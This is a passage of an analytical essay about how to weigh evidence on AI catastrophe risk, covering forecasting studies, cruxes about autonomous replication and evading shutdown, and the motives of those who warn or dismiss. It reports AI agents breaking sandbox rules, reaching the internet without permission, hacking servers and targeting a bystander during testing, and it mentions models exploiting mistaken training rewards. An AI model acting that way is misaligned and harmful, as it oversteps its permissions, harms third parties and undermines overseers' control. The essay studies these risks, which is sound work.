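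Evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems are more prone to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues cite early signs that more capable systems are more likely to discover and exploit unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. But Mythos 5.2, a newer and stronger model than Mythos 5, broke the sandbox rules far less often, although test awareness may explain part of the difference. Developers change their training methods with each model, so comparing two models can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of different training. Even a smooth trend so far wouldn't guarantee a smooth future, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that propensities might change suddenly with scale.

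The February report's account of capability has become outdated faster. It found that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and couldn't operate alone for as long as loss of control would require. GPT-6.2 Astra has since worked unaided for long periods on Zero Energy. That is still far from surviving indefinitely while people try to shut it down, but it makes limited ability a weaker reason for confidence than it was in February.

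The third condition, opportunity, is largely under people's control. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the systems around an AI agent are, what the agent can reach, and what it has permission to do. Limiting these reduces the danger whether a model is mistaken, over-eager or hostile, but it also makes the model less useful. In October, for example, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

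## What forecasters said would change their minds, and what did

People who decide what a demonstration means only after seeing it can easily interpret it to fit what they already believe. Some forecasters have tried to avoid this by writing down beforehand which events would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and by how much.

The attempt grew out of a failure to agree in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) recounts that the institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.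 Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, and that a few months was too little time to absorb it while discussing dozens of other questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes the study. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of the worried participants.

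For eight weeks the two camps read, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both camps were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, leaves fewer than a million people or almost no economy. This question is close to the fear of extinction but hardly measures the other three fears.

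The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected after GPT-4's release that March, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because in a survey afterwards each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

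### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. Nearly all of the cruxes would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Their probability of catastrophe if the answer was no can be calculated from these estimates and their current probability, which must equal the average of the other two, weighted by the chance of each answer.

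The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects an answer to change their estimate. A question scores low if it is about a terrifying event that almost certainly won't happen, or a likely event that would barely change the estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with a sceptic who puts existential catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some crux comes true. If it does, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The figures are consistent:

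20% × 3.37% + 80% × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

A yes moves this sceptic's odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to about 1:28.7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.45. The sceptic thinks a yes is about 67% likely if catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if it isn't.

The value of information combines both possible changes. If *p* is the old probability and *q* the new one, the size of a change is:

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

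The logarithms make a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would under simple subtraction. For the sceptic in the example, D is 0.0175 after a yes and 0.0023 after a no, and the weighted average is 0.0053. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.056. The crux therefore scores about 9.5% of what certainty would, the same share that the median sceptic could expect from their own best question. For the concerned group, the corresponding figure was 5.3%.

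### The crux about replication and shutdown

One question did more than any other to bring the camps together. Participants forecast whether, by the end of 2030, ARC Evals (now METR) "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that the most advanced models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation of them.

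The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. After a yes, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe would be 1%, ten times their starting point. After a no, it would stay at 0.1%. The concerned group's medians were 25% after a yes and about 22.8% after a no. (An appendix gives the typical sceptic's change after a yes as much smaller, from 0.1% to 0.25%.)

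Many sceptics distrusted arguments that chain several theoretical steps, because in their experience events rarely follow such chains. A finding by evaluators would replace some of those steps with an observation. One sceptic, under the alias Kim, would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5% after such a finding, reasoning that "an AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing" and that a single mistake or ill-tempered person might set one off. Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, so the jump is consistent with the low starting estimate.

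Not everybody read this finding as bad news. Ume, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile system clever enough to do all this would not reveal it to testers, so a system that did reveal it was probably on our side. James, a sceptic, pointed out that evaluators could answer yes even if a model could barely do the three things and had never done them outside a test. He was distinguishing capability from propensity, and the question as worded measures only capability.

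Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair of opponents in the middle of their ranking to explain why such an important question would close only about 5% of the gap.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

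A yes would move Yael and Blake further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Only a no would bring them closer. Averaging their odds of a yes gives about 22%, and weighting the two gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, 4.6% smaller than before. (The published figure is 5.35%, apparently because it uses the logarithmic version of the measure.) The best crux in the study was therefore expected to narrow the disagreement mainly by reassuring the worried if nothing alarming turned up by 2030.

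The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect any question to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Participants considered the questions one at a time, so nobody knows how they would respond to several surprising answers at once.

### What has come true so far

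The evidence from 2026 only partly meets the terms of the replication question, and it is strongest on acquiring resources. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a hardened test network, in every attempt. But neither result showed a model keeping a computer it had broken into as a place to run, and neither tested whether a model could copy itself. Zero Energy also had no defenders watching it, so nobody was trying to shut Astra down. Two concerned participants had called evading shutdown the hardest of the three abilities, because copies running on rented machines leave records that investigators can follow. The question remains open until the end of 2030.

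Several other questions in the study are close to the demonstrations of 2026.

| By 2030 | Chance of a yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe: yes / no | Sceptics' estimate: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI plays a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
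| An AI system causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly as one person's estimates would.)

The mathematical question, whose list included the then-unsolved Millennium Prize problems, has been answered. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In 2023, the sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. The solution is one of the most impressive demonstrations of AI ability so far, but neither camp had expected it to greatly change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median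 estimate would even have fallen slightly.

The row on cyberattacks describes an outcome much worse than anything AI-enabled hackers are known to have done by early December 2026, yet the median participant in each camp would have changed their estimate by little or nothing. The worked example of a widely expected discovery used an invented likelihood ratio of 1.125 for extinction, and these forecasts suggest that informed people on both sides do reason roughly that way. They don't cover the chance of large-scale cyber damage itself, for which such an attack would be direct evidence.

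Events have partly met the conditions in the question about disabling a power-seeking system. The behaviours that count include hacking without being told to and manipulating people into helping. Claude Mythos 5 arguably did something of the kind in July, when it targeted an uninvolved software maintainer during AISI's hacking test. But for the answer to be yes, the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system. Anthropic responded in October with a much milder step, suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

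Another crux is whether an AI system will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. This may happen soon, and the sceptics said it would double their estimate of the risk to 0.2%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that the best AI forecasters would have scored about 31 in July 2026 and top professionals 36, and that the two would draw level about six months later. Beating a team is harder than matching an individual, because averaging ten people's forecasts cancels out many of their separate mistakes.

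These conditional forecasts deserve only moderate trust. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question in the table. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked again about one disaster scenario and allowed an hour, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the scenario occurred fell from 37% to 17%. The scenario would originally have raised their estimate, but now it would lower it. Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention to AI.

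### Wrong about the pace

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

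| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The real ratio is much lower because the same general improvement in language models produced all four.

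Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and other subjects, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The experts were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. One reading is that experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would explain why they were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

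Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasting contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

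Forecasts for 2025 went better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was that the best model would score 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. So people who followed AI closely most underestimated progress in hacking, the ability that caused the alarm of April 2026.

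Progress then exceeded almost everyone's forecasts again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. Todd had some stake in the result, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also reported an underestimate of his own. He had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on the hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI tracked, and they reached 94% by September.

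These misses have not made everybody expect human-level AI soon. For its June 2026 paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, so the superforecasters' median was now slightly earlier than the experts'. However, "every occupation" is a demanding standard, and the panel answered in April and May, before the most dramatic results of the summer and autumn.

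The tournament offers one test of whether being wrong about the pace of AI should lower our trust in someone's estimate of catastrophe. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about AI. But the score also counted accuracy on hydrogen prices, so it is only a rough guide to whether people who understand AI better are more worried about it.

In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. Raising that 90% to 100% would multiply the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by at most 1.11. To that extent, the sceptics had already allowed for very capable AI, so its early arrival would not refute what they said about extinction.

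The camps disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. James said his view would be quite different if the question covered the next few centuries. A sceptic like him should raise his estimate of the risk if he sees evidence that the process is faster than he thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gives a 10% chance that AI becomes the dominant force before 2100, and a 1% chance that extinction follows by then if it does. His estimate of extinction by 2100 is then 0.1%. If he raises the 10% to 60% because of the forecasting errors of recent years, his estimate becomes 0.6%, which is six times higher but still far below the concerned group's 20%.

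A sceptic who relies on the difficulty of killing everyone has less reason to change their mind, since mathematics benchmarks don't measure that difficulty. But some sceptics are confident because of a general rule that the world changes slowly, which Rosenberg and colleagues found to be common among the sceptics. They use this rule to forecast both benchmarks and extinction, so if it has repeatedly failed for benchmarks, it deserves less trust for extinction too. Similarly, worried people who foresaw the rapid progress have earned trust in their forecasts about capability, but their forecasts about whether capable systems will turn against people, or succeed if they do, have not yet been tested.

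### An evening at Harvard

Arguments can change people's estimates even without a new demonstration. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much they did so at one event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. His talk lasted 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for another 35, and the audience asked questions after that. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

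They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up one answer category, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look larger than the 6.4-point rise in the average.

Of the 89 audience members, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more their answers changed.

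| Previous familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried, too few to show a trend. We would expect this if people respond to what is new to them. Someone who already knows an argument has taken it into account, just as someone who expected a model to find a zero-day has little reason to react when one does. The pattern also fits the eight-week study, where well-read participants on both sides hardly changed their views.

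The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares did not survey a comparison group that heard a sceptical speaker, or follow up to see whether the change lasted. The speaker co-wrote the study, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. The results are decent evidence that an hour of argument changes newcomers' estimates, but not that it makes those estimates more accurate.

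### Is there a fire alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would make people generally agree that human-level AI was close. He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. People looked to one another to decide whether to worry, and the others appeared calm.

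Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Smoke doesn't do this, even though it is often better evidence of a fire. He expected plenty of evidence that artificial general intelligence was coming but no equivalent of the alarm, because after each new result respectable people could still say that it was decades away. He had once asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. He concluded that few people had a definite idea of what they would count as a warning.

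Events since then support part of this. In 2026 a model found flaws across the world's software, agents broke out of a test, and AI solved a famous mathematical problem. Yet LeCun and Amodei drew opposite conclusions from the same break-in. The 2023 study supports it more firmly, because its participants spent weeks looking for something that would work as an alarm, and they expected the best one they found to close a twentieth of the gap.

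The social part of Yudkowsky's argument has held up less well. People can now worry about AI in public without looking foolish. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a poll that July in which 70% of American voters agreed with it. By the autumn of 2026, several company leaders were calling for slower development. No single event caused this change. People still disagree about how likely catastrophe is, but they no longer need to agree on a probability before they can act together. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023, three did so because they saw others beginning to react.

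Continued disagreement is also weak evidence that the danger is real. Yudkowsky expected people to keep disagreeing until human-level AI arrived, but they would also keep disagreeing if the worried camp were wrong, because no demonstration so far comes close to settling whether AI would cause human extinction.

Large-scale cyber damage has something like a fire alarm. When the PHP flaws became public in October 2026, governments told people to update their servers, and some agencies took websites offline. People could act without first settling how dangerous AI was, because the flaws were specific, trusted officials had confirmed them, and everyone knew what to do. Loss of control has no such alarm yet. The replication question could become one if governments and companies agreed in advance what they would do when an evaluator answered yes.

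## The motives and track record of those who warn and those who dismiss

Few people can check for themselves whether a model has broken into a hardened network. Most hear about it from a company, a government institute, a rival or a journalist, and have to decide how far to believe it. The likelihood ratio applies again here, since a person's warning is evidence of danger to the extent that they would have said something else if there were no danger.

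A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. Suppose a firm that sells security software is 95% likely to warn about a new AI model if the danger is real and 80% likely to warn if it isn't, because warnings bring in customers. (The numbers are invented.) The firm's warning is only about 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises a 5% estimate of large-scale cyber damage to about 6%. If the firm instead said there was nothing to worry about, the estimate should fall to about 1.3%, because the firm is a quarter as likely to say that when the danger is real (5%) as when it isn't (20%).

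Even a sincere warning from someone who works in AI safety may partly reflect what they believed before they saw any evidence, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in the field.

In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, says security firms and security officers have a rational incentive to point out the worst possible consequences, even if they privately expect much less. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". A security officer who gives no warning before a break-in may lose their job, whereas a false alarm wastes some money.

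In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists security vendors, banks and insurers among the signatories. Security vendors stand to gain from telling customers that attackers are about to get better, so their signatures are weak evidence for the warning. Banks have less to gain, so their signatures are somewhat stronger evidence, though signing a letter takes almost no effort.

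### The charge that fear is good for business

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks complained that Anthropic had stirred up state laws that hurt start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

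Critics with very different politics now make similar charges. From the right, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, describes the alarm as a bid for an industry cartel that becomes "too big to fail". From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, attributes some of the concern about Mythos to a deliberate publicity campaign in support of regulatory capture. Partisanship alone is unlikely to explain charges from such a range of critics. But they all reason from the same public facts about who would benefit, and none reports inside knowledge of such a strategy.

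Karpf (2026) makes the most careful version of this criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf thinks Dario Amodei believes what he says, but that this belief comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic wants the government to require testing that it already does, which would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Karpf predicts that the company will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

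The proposals do little to show whether a company is motivated by concern or self-interest, and it can easily have both motives. A company that believed its own warnings would propose much the same things, since it would already be doing the tests it considered necessary and would want its rivals to do them too.

The charge of regulatory capture is also stronger against some claims than others. Whether FreeBSD contained a serious flaw doesn't depend on what Anthropic wants from Congress. Outsiders have much less to check when the claim is about how soon such flaws will lead to disaster, or which law would prevent it.

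### What warnings cost the people who make them

One reply to the marketing charge is that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing Mythos Preview, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). If so, a company that didn't believe its own warning would have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues, however, that a company with the best model has little to lose by creating buzz while it prepares a commercial product. Anthropic also set a price for its early partners, although it covered $100 million of their use with credits. And the sacrifice was temporary, since by the summer the company was offering newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

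Those newer models provide a better reply, because the alarm had led the government to intervene. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If the warnings were a scheme to obtain friendly regulation, it had gone badly by July, though that doesn't rule out the motive.

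A stronger reply is that outsiders can check some of the claims, either now or when Anthropic releases the reports whose hashes it has published. The company would have been much less likely to make those claims if they were false. This reasoning doesn't rule out exaggeration in claims that nobody can check.

Some of the people who warn have no AI product to sell. Hinton and Bengio are the best known, and Coxon left Anthropic before giving his warning. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so leaving one is a more expensive way to express concern than signing a letter. These people's warnings can't be a plan to sell Claude, though they may still want attention, funding or book sales, or be attached to a view they have defended for years.

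OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in embarrassed the company, but it is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because the story might well have come out anyway. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the police before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. The break-in itself is well established, because Hugging Face reported it independently.

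### Who profits from dismissal

Sacks is a venture capitalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). So is Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Investors in young AI companies generally do better when governments leave them alone. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). An investor with his interests might well have said this whether or not the danger was real, so it deserves the same discount as a security vendor's warning.

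The financial incentive to dismiss the warnings is larger than any security vendor's incentive to issue them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that the AI story supports roughly 40% of the stock market. Anyone whose wealth depends on those shares has a reason to hope that the warnings are wrong.

AISLE, whose experiments made Mythos Preview look less special, sells a competing product. Professional sceptics have reputations to protect. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus judged that it was "probably not as bad as they say" before he had used the model, though he presented this as a bet. None of this makes them wrong. The credibility of both AISLE's replications and the flaws Anthropic reported depends on whether others can reproduce them.

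AI companies have reasons to dismiss some dangers and stress others. A company gains by portraying its technology as powerful and its rivals as careless, and loses if customers think its own product is unsafe. Its statements are therefore most informative when it reports a failure of its own model that nobody else would have discovered.

### GPT-2, the model that was too dangerous to release

Sceptics of the Mythos announcement often recall February 2019, when OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2. OpenAI later sold its successors, and no catastrophe followed. The episode has become the standard example of a false alarm from an AI company.

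OpenAI's claims had been fairly modest. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs and that people might use such systems to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. None of these is one of the four fears. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The public evidence was also thin, consisting largely of test scores and hand-picked sample texts, and getting a good sample took a few tries.

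OpenAI then released larger and larger versions of GPT-2. By August, five other groups had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. One of the replicators, Vanya Cohen, argued that withholding GPT-2 mainly slowed research on countermeasures, since models like it were the best tools for detecting the fake text they generate. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but asked "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

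OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be relied on by itself.

The prevention paradox is a weak defence of OpenAI's alarm, because withholding GPT-2 can't explain much of the lack of misuse. Copies of the model existed outside OpenAI's control months before the full release, and the company still found no wave of misuse. The alarm was probably excessive for GPT-2 itself, but it was a much better judgement about where the technology was going. OpenAI wrote that August that the problems of large models would grow, and machine-written spam and fake articles did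 become common once stronger models arrived. They have been a nuisance and sometimes worse, but society has largely adapted to them.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, so the decisions to withhold GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were not made by two independent groups. People who were willing to withhold GPT-2 might also withhold a model that was only moderately dangerous, which makes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, by itself, weaker evidence that the model is very dangerous.

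The evidence for the model's ability doesn't depend on that decision, though. Software makers have fixed flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a government institute watched it take over a test network. In 2019, outsiders could see that GPT-2 wrote well, but they could only guess whether people would do much harm with good fake text. With Mythos Preview, the ability to attack software was itself the worrying part, and others could test it. The two cases are most alike on how much harm will follow. Both developers inferred this from what their model could do, and both times others caught up within months.

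### Thirty years of "the day after"

On 9 October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a disaster (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "the day after"*). According to Komolov's summary (2026) in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months, perhaps a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it ran such exercises but didn't regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

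In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who studies how people talk about cyber threats, traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the phrase into a method for planning exercises, and in 1996 published one in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Others followed, with names such as Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and Cybergeddon. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

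Lawson thinks all these stories follow one script, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the story frightens it into acting sooner. He says journalists then treat serious people's rehearsals for a disaster as evidence that one is coming. He compares the AI companies' exercises to content marketing, material that looks like research but exists to sell something. He thinks the intended audience is Congress, whose members the companies were "racing to educate".

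Lawson is right that an exercise is no evidence of the event it simulates. Companies hold fire drills without expecting a fire. But this also weakens his historical argument, because a scenario is not a forecast. Participants in RAND's 1996 exercise considered what the United States should do if Iran attacked, and the lack of an attack in 1997 didn't prove the exercise wrong. Only statements of what would happen and by when can be counted as failed predictions. Lawson accepts that planning is valuable and that some researchers are trying to make war games more rigorous.

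The warnings of 2026 are more specific than most, but several would be hard to prove wrong.

| Warning | Falls due | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| March: Mythos makes massive cyberattacks in 2026 more likely | End of 2026 | A quiet year, but only slightly, because "more likely" sets no number |
| August: AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months | Early 2027 | No rise in such attacks; in fact they rose in the autumn |
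| September: a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | Tests showing that agents can't do it, since a swarm might be capable and never try |
| October: a major event will happen | October 2027 at the latest | A quiet year, though the insiders gave no probability |

The March warning reached the public third-hand. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks* cites an Axios report of what Anthropic had privately told officials. The September warning came from Amodei, who called it "my worry". The October expectation comes closest to a forecast, but its sources are anonymous, so their reputations won't suffer if it proves wrong. The insiders could fix this by publishing a probability and defining what counts as a major event, as participants in scored forecasts must.

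### When the record is bad but the attackers have changed

Thirty years of false alarms can support two different conclusions, one of which is about the people who warn. If they predict disaster every year regardless of the facts, their next prediction provides almost no evidence of danger, even if attackers have become more capable. We should ignore the prediction and look at what attackers can do.

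Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, estimates that something that has never happened in *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the coming year. Thirty years without a catastrophe give a chance of 1/32, or about 3%, for the coming year and about 24% for the next ten years. The rule favors pessimists because it starts by treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely. Still, it shows that thirty years is too short a record to justify ignoring the risk.

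It also assumes that the coming years will resemble the past, which is what the two sides dispute. Whether the old record still applies depends on how much attackers lacked the skill, which AI can now supply, and how much they were holding back.

Lewis thinks the leading cyber powers have mostly held back from destructive attacks. The United States, Russia, China and a few others have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years, at greater expense, but a destructive attack could start a larger conflict. The scarcity of such attacks so far should remain a fair guide to what these countries will do while that restraint lasts. But Lewis also says systems like Mythos will mainly benefit countries and criminals who previously lacked the resources. Fear of escalation may not restrain them all, and their past behaviour shows little about what they will do with abilities they never had.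 He expects a surge of damaging and expensive crime but no existential threat.

Critics of AI warnings also cite the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Strom, for example, describes AI doom as Y2K, climate change and COVID rolled into one. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years and vast sums on repairs, and in the end there were only scattered and mostly minor failures.

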